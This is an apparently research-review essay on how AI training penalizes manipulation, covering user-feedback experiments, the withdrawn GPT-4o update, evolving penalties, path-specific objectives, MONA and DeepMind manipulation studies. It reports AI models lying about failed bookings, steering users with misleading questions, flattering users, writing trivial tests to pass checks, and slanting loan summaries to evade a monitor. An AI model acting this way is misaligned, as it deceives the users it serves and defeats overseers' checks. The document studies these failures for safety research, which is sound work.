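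In a follow-up with equal numbers of exploitable and non-exploitable users, the descriptions differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for the exploitable ones. The model still learned to target the exploitable users, and it did so faster than when the descriptions had called them gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

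In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded during the conversation. It did so less accurately, but still behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with other users.

The same kind of response may earn a different reward from different users. A penalty large enough to make honesty the best choice with the average user may be too small with the few who strongly reward being misled. Because these users are rare, the average manipulation score would still be low, so tests have to include enough conversations with them.

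### Safety data and judge models

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by adding standard safety data to every round of training. This data contains pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. The researchers used that response as a good example and the other as a bad one. Even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples, it was not particularly effective.

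Next, they had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations before training, in four ways:

1. The judge model got a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour, and the researchers discarded what it flagged.
2. The judge model got a longer set of principles, and the researchers again discarded what it flagged.
3. The judge model rated harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded any conversation that scored above 2.
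4. The judge model got the general instruction from the first version, but the researchers trained on flagged conversations as bad examples.

Only the fourth version works like a penalty, since the other three only screen the training data. The judge model also checked mainly for harm, and a harmful response is not necessarily manipulative. The study is therefore stronger evidence about filtering than about penalties on manipulation.

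The judge model often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions was clearly the best. The researchers also combined the 1-to-5 rating with training on bad examples, hoping to get the advantages of both, but the benefits were not additive.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from learning to lie, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" A user who gave up on the trip would not find out that the tool had failed, so the model avoided a bad rating without lying. Williams and colleagues cite training results from all four versions as evidence of this pattern.

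It closely resembles the λ = 1 column of the table. Honesty received little reward because users disliked hearing about the error, and lying was no longer rewarded because the judge model caught it. Steering the conversation with a question about the weather was harder to recognize as manipulation. Some steering also appeared in training without a filter, so the model had not invented the tactic in response to the judge. Filtering removed lying, which left steering as the most rewarding tactic that passed the filter.

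The failure is more striking because the researchers had shown the judge model the failed tool calls and told it that users could not see them and that hiding an error was an example of deception. A human reader with the same information would probably be suspicious of the weather question, though many individual questions like it would be reasonable.

### Two ways the filter failed

Williams and colleagues examined the conversations that had passed the filter and found that the problems differed by setting. In the booking and advice settings, many of those conversations still contained problematic behaviour that the judge model had missed, so the model being trained continued to learn from it. This is the same kind of small detection gap as in the invented example.

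In the therapy and political settings, the judge model was much better at filtering out harmful conversations. Those that remained were mostly borderline cases it had rated harmless, but the model trained on them still produced clearly harmful replies. The selection model doesn't predict this because it treats each kind of response separately, whereas a language model generalizes from one kind to another.

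Suppose two therapy replies both pass the filter. One says quitting smoking is worth the effort, and the other says there's no hurry. If users consistently prefer the second, training can teach the model a general tendency to go along with what the user wants. In another conversation, the same tendency may lead the model to openly encourage smoking. The filter would remove that reply from the training data, but nothing would train the model to avoid giving it.

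Training on flagged replies as bad examples should help with this problem because it pushes the model away from them, but the mixed results for the fourth version suggest that this was not always enough. A developer would also have to check the unflagged replies to see whether users are rewarding a slightly worse version of otherwise acceptable behaviour. This is harder than finding clear violations, because each reply may be acceptable on its own.

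### Benchmark scores and written reasoning

Williams and colleagues also checked whether existing tests would have revealed the harm. They used two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. One sycophancy test compares a model's answers to quiz questions with and without an answer suggested by the user. The other compares a model's feedback on a piece of writing when the user says they like it, dislike it or wrote it themselves.

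Training on user feedback often had no effect on these benchmark scores. The therapy model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original model. Adding safety data improved the therapy model's scores, but the model was still harmful in therapy conversations. A developer who relied on the scores would have wrongly concluded that the safety data had worked.

The researchers then let a model write out its reasoning before it replied. They used a therapy model trained with 10% exploitable users and gave it the same user with and without the traits that marked exploitable users. Training had never included written reasoning, but it had changed the model's reasoning as well as its replies. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the description of the user. It also quite often proposed manipulating or deceiving the user for the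 user's own benefit. It rarely stated a harmful aim without such an excuse.

Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning). They draw no firm conclusion about intent from it, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model chose its reply. A developer's detector that searched for stated plans to harm the user would find few, because most of the harmful reasoning reads like concern for the user's welfare. The openly manipulative passages would be easier to find, but they came from a model that had never had a reason to hide them.

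### What the simulations can show

These experiments show that a model can learn targeted manipulation from user feedback, but not how often it would do so in a real product. The users were language models following instructions, and the booking tool failed every time. The researchers also call the link between harmful choices and good ratings in the advice setting unrealistic. They did not test real users, partly because exposing people to the trained models could have been unethical. They argue that the 2% result makes realism less important, since only a few real users would have to give feedback that rewards manipulation for the problem to arise.

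All the trained models were small models from 2024. A stronger judge model would presumably have caught more than GPT-4o-mini, but a stronger assistant might also have found better tactics, and it is unclear which change would matter more. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini for most of their measurements of harm, so some manipulation that got past the filter may be missing from the results too. They tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became too unstable to show whether longer conversations lead to more manipulation.

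### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic with real users. OpenAI's account mentions no separate penalty for manipulation in the training. OpenAI believes the main reward signal had restrained sycophancy until the update's combined changes weakened that signal.

The selection model suggests how this can happen even when nobody changes the restraint. Suppose a developer sets λ = 2 in the example, so that honest responses earn 0.40 and subtly manipulative ones earn 0.35. The developer then adds a user-feedback signal that raises the reward of the subtly manipulative responses by 0.10. These responses now earn 0.45, and λ* rises from 1.67 to 2.33. A penalty weight adequate for one reward can therefore become too small when the reward changes. Each addition may also look harmless on its own, as OpenAI says its changes did.

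OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. By that Sunday, it saw that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the problem, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and described the model's replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

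Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy, and none of the evaluations required for release tracked it. OpenAI gave more weight to good results from automated tests and a trial with users than to the testers' impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI later used a sycophancy score in training with better results, and measured sycophancy fell sharply in GPT-5. The version that reasons before it answers, gpt-5-thinking, had the lowest score, 0.040. But a lower score cannot show whether other ways of winning approval became more common, such as leaving out an unwelcome fact without praising or agreeing with anyone.

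### Penalties that change during training

If a model moves to a form of influence that the detector misses, the developer can update the detector and continue training. Baldo and colleagues automated this process in October 2026. Their method, Dynalize, started with no list of penalties. Every five training steps, a large language model read 32 recent responses and their rewards, and looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to score highly. It could propose one new penalty at a time, and only if it had found the habit in responses to at least two prompts. A second check rejected proposals that duplicated an existing penalty. A smaller judge model then applied the whole list to every response, and Dynalize removed a penalty when the model being trained stopped triggering it.

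The comparison run used only the preference reward model. In counselling, a judge model scored simulated conversations from 1 to 6 on a separate benchmark. Late in training, the model with evolving penalties averaged 3.84, compared with 3.39 for the model without them. In creative writing, the scores were 60.8 and 56.0 out of 100. The penalized counselling model received a slightly lower score from the reward model (0.92 against 1.00) despite its higher benchmark score, which would be consistent with the penalties removing undeserved reward. Two other judge models' ratings of the same counselling conversations showed similar or larger improvements.

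Without penalties, over 90% of the counselling replies showed at least one of the habits on the final list, and the average reply showed more than four. With penalties, the average was below two. Some habits disappeared within a few steps, but the most common ones persisted at low rates.

Most of the 20 counselling penalties concerned style, such as asking several questions at once or offering the patient a list of options. A few came closer to manipulation. One penalized the model for telling patients they had realized something before they had said so, a habit that could lead someone to accept an interpretation that was not their own. But the penalties were meant to catch habits that made replies worse, and nobody tested whether they reduced manipulation.

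At step 25 the method added a penalty for explaining the science behind an exercise when the patient hadn't asked. It added further penalties for similar explanations at steps 57, 102, 162 and 177, each with a slightly different description. The model may have kept producing new versions of a habit that the reward model scored highly, or the check for duplicate penalties may have been too lenient and the replies had changed little. The evidence is clearer for the habit of opening with "Okay", which spread just as it had without penalties until one covered it explicitly.

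Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 comparisons favouring replies without the listed habits to the original 30,000 or so, and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a counselling model against it, benchmark quality again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and most of the habits that emerged were different from the earlier ones. Training on conversations of up to four replies did not prevent the problem either. Adding evolving penalties again improved benchmark results, both with the new reward model and in the longer conversations.

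Updating penalties can thus improve the result even if they never cover every fault. Suppose a new penalty in the selection model raises the flag rate for subtle manipulation from 20% to 70%. The detection gap then grows from 0.15 to 0.65, and λ* falls from 1.67 to about 0.38. A developer who keeps updating the penalty to catch new forms of manipulation can use a modest weight, which also penalizes honest answers less.

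The evidence for this comes from only two tasks, counselling and creative writing. The method can respond only to habits that already appear in the responses, and the proposing model also has to identify them as bad. That is fairly easy when a reply contains four questions, but much harder when an assistant never mentions the cheapest broadband package.

Wong and colleagues studied three other settings, including sycophancy in medical chat. They found that simple penalties often failed to stop unwanted behaviour, while better-designed penalties in some cases reduced it to its level before training.

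### When manipulation changes its form

A developer can't tell from a fall in flagged responses alone whether manipulation has become rarer or only harder to detect. In the selection model at β = 50, training without a penalty makes nearly every response overtly manipulative, and the detector flags about 90% of them. With λ = 1, it flags only 14%, but 60% of the responses are still manipulative. With λ = 2, it flags about 5%, and nearly all the responses are honest. The difference between 14% and 5% is small compared with the original 90%, so a developer who didn't know the detector's false-positive rate could easily mistake the λ = 1 result for the λ = 2 result.

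A penalty reduces manipulation when, for each kind the model might produce, the penalty weight λ times the detection gap is larger than the extra reward that kind gets over an honest answer. A weight large enough for the kind with the highest reward can be too small for another kind that gets nearly as much reward and is much harder to detect. The penalty may then still slow the spread of the second kind, and light training may end before it becomes common. Longer training is more likely to replace the first kind with the second.

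Manipulation's advantage over honesty also depends on how well honest replies score. In the booking setting, the honest reply was that the tool had failed, and users rated the assistant lower for saying so. Tactics that hid the failure avoided that lower rating, so honesty could earn the most reward only if the judge model caught every such tactic.

Replacing one form of manipulation with another that seems milder is not always progress, because users may be less likely to notice the new form. Williams and colleagues observe that users would probably have found out about the false bookings eventually. A traveller who arrives to find no reservation knows that the assistant was wrong, and can complain or stop trusting it. But someone who cancels a trip because of a remark about the weather may never suspect anything, and may even give the assistant a thumbs up.

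## Alternatives to a direct penalty

A penalty works only if its detector identifies every kind of manipulation that earns more reward than an honest answer. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train a model without scoring manipulation. One is to change the reward so that influencing the user doesn't increase it. Another is to have a judge assess whole responses against written norms, so that the assessment can take context into account.

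### Finding the incentive in a diagram

To see where an incentive to influence the user comes from, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use a causal influence diagram. It has a node for the system's decision, a node for its reward and a node for each other relevant variable. An arrow joins two nodes if the first directly affects the second. The diagram for the retention-trained assistant is

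reply → user's wish to stay → retention → reward.

A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can change its reward by using its decision to control that variable. Formally, the incentive exists if the system could change its reward by choosing its effect on this one variable separately from all its other effects. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. The user's wish to stay is on such a path, so the diagram allows an incentive to control it.

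The diagram shows only that the incentive is possible. The arrows would be the same even if nothing the assistant wrote could change anyone's wish to stay, in which case there would be no incentive. A diagram also cannot show which of two incentives is stronger, and whoever draws it must already know what affects what.

The advice-trained assistant earns its reward when the user knows the consequences of cancelling, so its diagram has two branches:

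reply → user's knowledge → reward

user's knowledge → wish to stay → retention.

The assistant's reply still affects the user's wish to stay, but no arrow in the causal model leads from that wish to the reward. The assistant therefore has a control incentive on what the user knows but not on whether the user stays. Ward and colleagues show that the same graphical test applies to their definition of intent, so removing the path also removes the intent. Unlike the tests of intent described earlier, this one needs only the reward and a causal model of the situation, and a developer can apply it before training starts.

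Everitt and colleagues use the diagram to redesign a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The original system may gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. In the redesign, the reward is the number of clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The system can still increase its reward by choosing posts that suit those opinions, but not by changing them. However, if the separate model were trained on clicks from people who had already read a long series of posts, its predictions would reflect the effects of that reading rather than only the user's original opinions. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest training it to predict the clicks on each post when a user sees that post alone.

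### Calculating reward without the user's changed wishes

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this idea into a general training method. They call part of a situation "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be and deliberate action can easily do harm through it. A person's political beliefs may be an example. The method has four steps:

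1. The developer decides which parts of the situation are delicate.
2. The developer estimates the natural course of those parts, meaning how they would develop if the system took some default action.
3. For each action the system might take, the developer calculates the reward with the delicate parts following their natural course and everything else responding to the action.
4. Training maximizes this calculated reward.

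In symbols, if a is the action, ā the default action and Z the delicate part, the system maximizes

U(a, Z under ā)

instead of U(a, Z under a), where U is the total reward.

In the subscription case, suppose the company's reward is 1 point if the user stays and 0.5 points if the user can afterwards explain what cancelling involves. As before, 60% of users stay after the warning about history and price, 30% after bare instructions and 30% if nobody replies. A third possible reply is that the support team will lose their jobs if people keep leaving, and 90% of users stay after it. The developer treats the wish to stay as delicate and uses no reply as the default.

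| Reply | Users who stay | Users who understand | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| Bare instructions | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Guilt trip | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.50 |

Under the ordinary reward, the guilt trip scores highest. The path-specific reward removes this advantage without a detector that recognizes the guilt trip. It counts 30% of users as staying whatever the assistant writes, so the guilt trip scores no higher than the instructions, and the warning scores highest because it informs people.

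A penalty on influence gives the system an incentive to keep the user's wishes close to the baseline, whereas a path-specific objective gives it no incentive to change or preserve them. Under a path-specific objective, an assistant that explains why antibiotics don't cure colds loses no reward if the user then decides not to ask for them. The choice of baseline also matters less, at least in this example, because changing it from 30% to 50% would add the same amount to every reply's score. It matters more when the value of a reply depends on what the user wants, as it does for a recommender, and choosing a natural baseline is then difficult for the reasons given earlier.

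Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this indifference in a small simulated world. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path. The long path earns 1 point, and the short path earns 10 once the agent has pushed the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person, but an agent trained as if the person always stayed on the path takes the long way, even without a penalty for pushing. In another version, each action has a 10% chance of being random, so the agent sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then takes the short path. An assistant trained this way might similarly have no reason to frighten a user, but also no reason to avoid benefiting from a fright it had caused by accident.

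### Deciding what to protect

Somebody still has to choose the delicate parts, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision. In the subscription case, protecting only the wish to stay would still let the assistant keep people by giving instructions so muddled that 60% of the users who want to leave never find the right button. Users' wishes wouldn't change, but 72% of them would stay. Even if only 10% understood what cancelling involves, the reply would earn 0.77 points, more than the warning.

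The developer could also protect the user's ability to cancel. But the developer should not protect everything about the user, because that would also remove the reward for improving the user's understanding, and the assistant would have no reason to explain anything. To list the delicate parts, the developer therefore has to decide which changes the assistant may seek. This is much the same question as which influence is manipulative, though it may be easier to answer for a few variables than for every possible reply.

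The calculation in step 3 is also harder than it looks in the table. In a longer conversation, the user's wish affects their next question, which affects the next reply. The developer has to work out what would have happened if the replies had affected everything except that wish. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments generally cannot establish such effects over several steps, so the developer needs a simulator or extra assumptions.

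### Influence without an incentive

A system may change people even when it has nothing to gain from doing so. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, that the delicate part must be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions, but they consider stability hard to prove.

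Their own recommender experiment did not meet this condition. It simulated ten types of user and ten types of article, and users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Averaged over 100 runs, three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it kept showing users the topics they already liked.

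Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman described a related problem in 2021. If the protected part of the user's state is statistically related to the reward, a system may influence it systematically without an incentive to do so. For example, the content that best matches a person's current views might also be the content that radicalizes them. A system trained only to match current views would then radicalize people as reliably as one trained to radicalize them.

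The same could happen with the reward for understanding. Users might remember the consequences of cancelling better if the assistant vividly described the history they would lose, with examples from their own old projects. Training would favour vivid descriptions because they improve recall. But these descriptions would also make the loss seem more painful, so the company would keep more users even though the reward does not count them. Whether this is manipulation depends on how much weight one gives to intent, because the effect on the user is the same whether or not it was intended.

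### Whether an explainer can be indifferent

Byrnes considers an AI that provides relevant information and has no stake in what the person ends up wanting. He thinks this AI would avoid manipulation in the ordinary sense, because it would not choose information to push the person in a particular direction. But he rejects this approach for what he considers the most important use of advanced AI, discovering unfamiliar truths and explaining them to people.

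He argues that someone who explains a difficult idea well looks for signs of confusion, works out the cause and tries another approach, because they care whether the listener understands. An AI that did not care what its listener came to believe would have no reason to do this, and its explanations would probably be useless. But an AI that does care chooses its words for their effect on someone's beliefs. Beliefs also affect desires, so it is hard to let the AI aim to change beliefs while staying indifferent to desires.

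This objection is strong against protecting all of a user's beliefs, but weaker against a reward that depends on the user's understanding and not on any particular decision. The diagram for the advice-trained assistant already has this form. A developer could ask users what happens to their saved history if they cancel, and reward the assistant when they answer correctly, whether or not they cancel. The assistant would have a reason to notice confusion and rephrase its answer, but would gain nothing from a user's decision to stay. Similarly, a teacher can try to help a class understand the arguments about a tax without trying to change how anyone votes.

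However, the results of a test of understanding depend on which questions it includes. If the questions cover the history a user would lose by cancelling a subscription but not the money they would save, the assistant will teach only the reasons for staying. Its explanations will still favour retention, even though its reward does not depend on it. The developer can list the main facts on both sides of a subscription decision, but on abortion, people will disagree about which facts belong in the test, just as they disagree about what belongs in a balanced answer.

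Byrnes also considers cases where the AI has discovered something that people do not yet know, so nobody has an answer key. In those cases, the most obvious sign that an explanation worked is that the user agrees with the AI, and rewarding agreement would bring back the incentive to persuade. The reply to Byrnes therefore works best for ordinary questions with known answers, which are a large part of what current assistants handle.

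### Rewarding one step at a time

A developer can limit how far into the future rewards count, instead of dividing the user's state into parts. Many of the rewards for influencing a user come long after the model acts. A companion chatbot might ask about a user's childhood on Monday because the answer makes it easier to keep them talking on Friday. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from the whole sequence, so if the user keeps talking on Friday, that reinforces the question asked on Monday.

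Sebastian Farquhar, who also led the work on path-specific objectives, later helped develop a method that breaks this connection. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each action earns only

immediate reward + the overseer's approval,

and later rewards do not count towards it. The overseer, who may be a person or a model, can look ahead and approve an action because it seems likely to be useful later. But the approval has to rest on a prediction, not on what actually happened. The system can still learn long plans, as long as the overseer can see why each step is a good idea. The childhood question would earn approval only if it seemed a good question on Monday.

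The paper proves that such a system has a control incentive on the current state and reward, but not on later states or rewards, while an ordinary system has one on all of them.

The researchers compared the two kinds of training in three settings, giving both the same rewards. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which earned reward by passing those tests. A judge model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The ordinarily trained model earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on a separate set of good tests. In another setting, a simple agent in a grid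 world learned to block a camera so it could collect a reward twice when it was trained ordinarily, but not when it was trained with MONA.

The remaining experiment is the closest to manipulation. A model summarized an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalized any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary. In the constructed data, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

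The ordinarily trained model scored above 0.4, and the MONA model scored about 0.4. Both kept the monitor's penalty below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, so by that measure neither appeared to be misbehaving. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely moved. The ordinarily trained model had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably but expressed doubts about an otherwise identical English teacher's, saying, for example, that her low disposable income needed careful consideration.

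The model learned to steer a decision by slanting a summary, and a detector that read every word of the summary missed it. Early in training, the slant worked even when an untrained copy of the model made the decision, so it did not yet depend on a private code. The detector may not have caused the model to disguise the slant, though. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still conveyed it through tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

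### What an overseer cannot see

Another loan experiment shows why the approval must not depend on results. The researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy decide on the loan, and used the outcome as the approval for the summary. The training otherwise followed MONA, but the model again learned to slant its summaries because a slanted summary now earned approval by swaying the copy.

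A user's thumbs up has the same weakness, since the user gives it after reading the response. To get the full benefit of MONA, a developer would need an overseer who judges each reply without seeing the user's reaction. That would remove the direct reward for learning what sways a particular user, but it would also discard useful information, such as whether the user found the explanation clear.

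MONA doesn't help when a single reply is enough to manipulate someone, as in most of the subscription examples. Farquhar and colleagues state that it cannot solve sycophancy in individual responses. Even where their proof holds, the system still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer, for example by making an action seem more useful than it is. A system limited to plans its overseer understands will also miss good plans the overseer would not have thought of. Partly for that reason, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

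### Written norms and the disclosure test

An overseer needs a standard for approving replies, and a detector's list of cues is a poor one. Developers have written longer documents describing how a model should behave, which a judge model can use to compare responses. Manipulation is one consideration among many in these documents.

The 2025 text of OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant not to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and counts psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as ways of steering. The assistant should still help users and businesses with their agendas in most cases. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, focuses more on how Claude influences people. Claude may use evidence, argument and demonstration, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not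 exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass someone's rational agency, and businesses that deploy it may not use it against users' interests, for instance by creating false urgency.

A judge applying the Model Spec's rule to the retention-trained assistant has to ask whose agenda the warning serves, and keeping customers is the company's agenda rather than the assistant's own. Under the constitution's rule, the judge asks whether the appeal to the user's self-interest is accurate and relevant. The warning passes this test because both facts are true and bear on the decision, but the guilt trip probably fails.

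The constitution also offers a test for doubtful cases. It is a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way that it would not be comfortable disclosing, or that it expects the person would be upset to discover. This improves on a penalty for covertness because it depends on what would happen if the user found out, not on whether they have noticed. The test would flag an assistant that left out the cheapest broadband package to sell a more expensive one, but not one that put the reassuring part of a test result first, since it could comfortably admit this and few users would mind.

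Some pressure passes the disclosure test because it is open. The lonely companion chatbot, for example, has disclosed its aim, so a judge would have to rely on the separate rule against exploiting weaknesses.

The test also assumes that the model knows why it wrote what it did. The retention-trained assistant might be comfortable explaining that users ought to know about their saved history, because it has no record of being rewarded for saying so. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on user feedback usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, and such a model would readily disclose its reasons. If a developer rewarded a model for passing the test, the model could stop using influence that it would rather hide, or it could become comfortable with more kinds of influence.

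A developer can avoid some of the difficulty of defining manipulation by describing the influence to real people and asking whether it would upset them. But people are sometimes upset by influence that was good for them. One user might resent learning that an assistant chose its words to get them to see a doctor, while another might be grateful.

### What norms gain and what they still need

The main advantage of norms is that a judge can apply them to the whole situation. Norms give the judge reasons to accept the tough coaching the runner asked for and the frightening but accurate answer about diabetes. They also cover methods nobody has listed, as long as the judge can see that a reply conceals something or exploits a weakness.

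They don't supply facts that the conversation lacks, such as the manufacturer's guarantee in the warranty example. They also don't settle what "relevant" or "rational agency" means, so two careful judges may read the same rule differently. Some of the raters' disagreement about the word "manipulation" would become disagreement about these words.

The earlier experiments give some reason to doubt that better wording alone will solve the problem. Yue and colleagues' instruction to respect users' autonomy did not lower every manipulation score, and Williams and colleagues' longer set of principles was not clearly better than their short instruction. Neither experiment used OpenAI's or Anthropic's documents, however.

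A model can still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. A broad judgement might make this harder, because a reply has to look honest, relevant and helpful at once, but it might also make the mistakes harder to find. When a model escapes a penalty for false urgency, a developer can search its replies for deadlines. A general score for good conduct gives no such starting point.

A developer can combine these methods. For example, a judge could apply the norms to each reply without seeing whether the user stayed, while a separate reward depended on whether the user understood the answer. Training would then not directly reward retention, and the judge would only need to catch replies that mislead or pressure users for other reasons. These would include flattery that the judge rates as highly as the user does, and true but slanted answers that the judge lacks the facts to question.

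## Requirements for a workable definition and how to test them

Whichever methods developers combine, they should decide before training what would count as failure, because otherwise almost any result can look acceptable afterwards. A workable definition would therefore look like an engineering specification, covering one kind of conversation and including tests that the penalty could fail.

### A specification for one assistant

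Suppose the subscription company wants to penalize manipulation when users talk about cancelling. Its specification could have eight requirements. The thresholds are invented, and another company could reasonably choose different ones.

1. The penalty covers a limited domain, namely conversations in which a user mentions cancelling. Two people independently sort 200 real conversations into those it covers and those it doesn't. The requirement fails if they disagree on more than 10, or if the detector works much worse in one of the company's countries than in the others.
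2. The specification names the beliefs and choices it protects. These are what happens to saved history, what it costs to leave or return, how to cancel, and whether to do so. The company asks outsiders to write manipulative replies and tries them on volunteers. The requirement fails if a reply does its work without changing anything on the list, for example by leaving people too embarrassed to contact the company again.
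3. The penalty exempts influence that the user requested or would accept. Researchers describe to a sample of users, in plain words, how a reply influenced them. The requirement fails if more than 5% object to influence that the penalty allowed, or if most accept a kind that it discouraged.
4. The company declares a baseline before it measures anything, for example a full and balanced answer. The requirement fails if a consumer adviser and the company's own retention staff cannot both accept that answer as fair, or if another answer they both accept would reverse the ranking of common replies.
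5. The company has evidence of why the model selected a response. It runs the behavioural test of intent on staff accounts and on users who have already saved their history. The requirement fails if the model warns ordinary users more often than staff, or keeps warning people about a loss they can't suffer.
6. The penalty rarely falls on honest answers. The requirement fails if the detector flags more than 1% of any important type of honest answer, such as accurate warnings about deleted data.
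7. The detection gap survives training. For the subtle manipulation in the earlier example, with λ = 2, the gap has to stay above 0.125. It was 0.15 before training, but the requirement fails if it is only 0.10 on the trained model's own responses.
8. Results are acceptable for the most vulnerable users. The company sets a limit for each group of users, and the requirement fails if any group exceeds its limit, however good the average is.

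Some of these tests take little work. In the sixth test, if the detector flagged 1% of honest warnings, the chance of seeing no flags in 300 of them would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A company that sees none can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. It needs a separate set of 300 for each type of honest answer, though, because a detector that never flags instructions may still flag warnings.

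The second requirement has a working precedent. Shen and colleagues wrote a belief statement for each question their participants could ask, such as "Companies generally act in users' best interests" for the question of whether to trust companies with personal data. Which statement people received explained 23% of the variation in their starting ratings, so the statements seem to have captured different beliefs. The researchers accept that people may interpret such broad statements differently. "Cancelling deletes my saved history" leaves less room for interpretation, but a list of only such facts would miss a guilt trip. The company also has to measure the user's choice itself.

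### Measuring process and outcome separately

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest example of this kind of testing. It reports nine studies of the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. The researchers separate process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is an attempt to get around someone's reasoning, whether or not it succeeds, while outcome harm depends on what the person then believes or does.

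Participants first gave a position on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies this was their support for a proposal, in finance how they would divide money between a safe and a risky fund, and in health their preference between two supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others talked for at least five exchanges with a model that the researchers had given a covert goal of moving them towards one side. The researchers also told the model to use manipulative cues with half of these people, and told it only not to deceive or make up information with the other half.

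Afterwards, participants stated their position again and had chances to act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. The researchers explained at the end that the groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

The researchers measured the process by having a judge model look for eight cues in each response: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, raising doubts about other people or institutions, raising doubts about the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. In the policy conversations, the judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when the model was told to use them and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. The researchers did not score the finance and health conversations because they had checked the judge only on policy.

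The outcomes differed much less. The table gives approximate percentages calculated from the published counts and odds ratios. "Changed sides" covers people who started against the side being promoted and ended in favour of it. "Strengthened" covers people who started neutral or in favour and moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale.

| Domain and outcome | Cue instructions | Covert goal only | Cards |
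|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy, strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Finance, changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance, strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Health, changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health, strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |

On policy issues, the two versions of the model did not differ significantly in either measure of belief, in petitions signed or in donations. The cues may still have helped somewhat, because the difference of about 3 points for people who changed sides has a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way. But if a penalty on cues had turned the first version into the second, the developer would have seen the share of responses with cues fall by 71%, while users' opinions moved almost as much as before.

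In health, the model changed more minds with the instructions than with the covert goal alone. With only the covert goal, it strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that built-in safeguards on health topics may have made the model less engaging, and participants rated it as more repetitive and less helpful on those topics. The health cards, which were presented as reviews from a focus group, were also unusually persuasive. In finance, the model strengthened more people's positions with the instructions but didn't change significantly more minds.

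Results also varied by country, with India differing significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. So a developer who has tested a penalty on British political conversations has little evidence about how it would work for Indian users asking about supplements. This lack of evidence is the main argument for limiting the domain.

### Which cues went with a change of mind

Akbulut and colleagues also found that participants were less likely to move towards the model's side when their conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to when their conversations contained attacks on an out-group or attempts to raise doubts about institutions and other people. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common cues, so a penalty that counted every cue equally would fall largely on tactics associated with less movement towards the model's side.

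These correlations are exploratory. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons, and the cues may not have caused the outcomes. For example, a model might appeal to guilt only after gentler arguments have failed. Guilt would then appear more often in conversations with stubborn participants, even if it worked on some of them.

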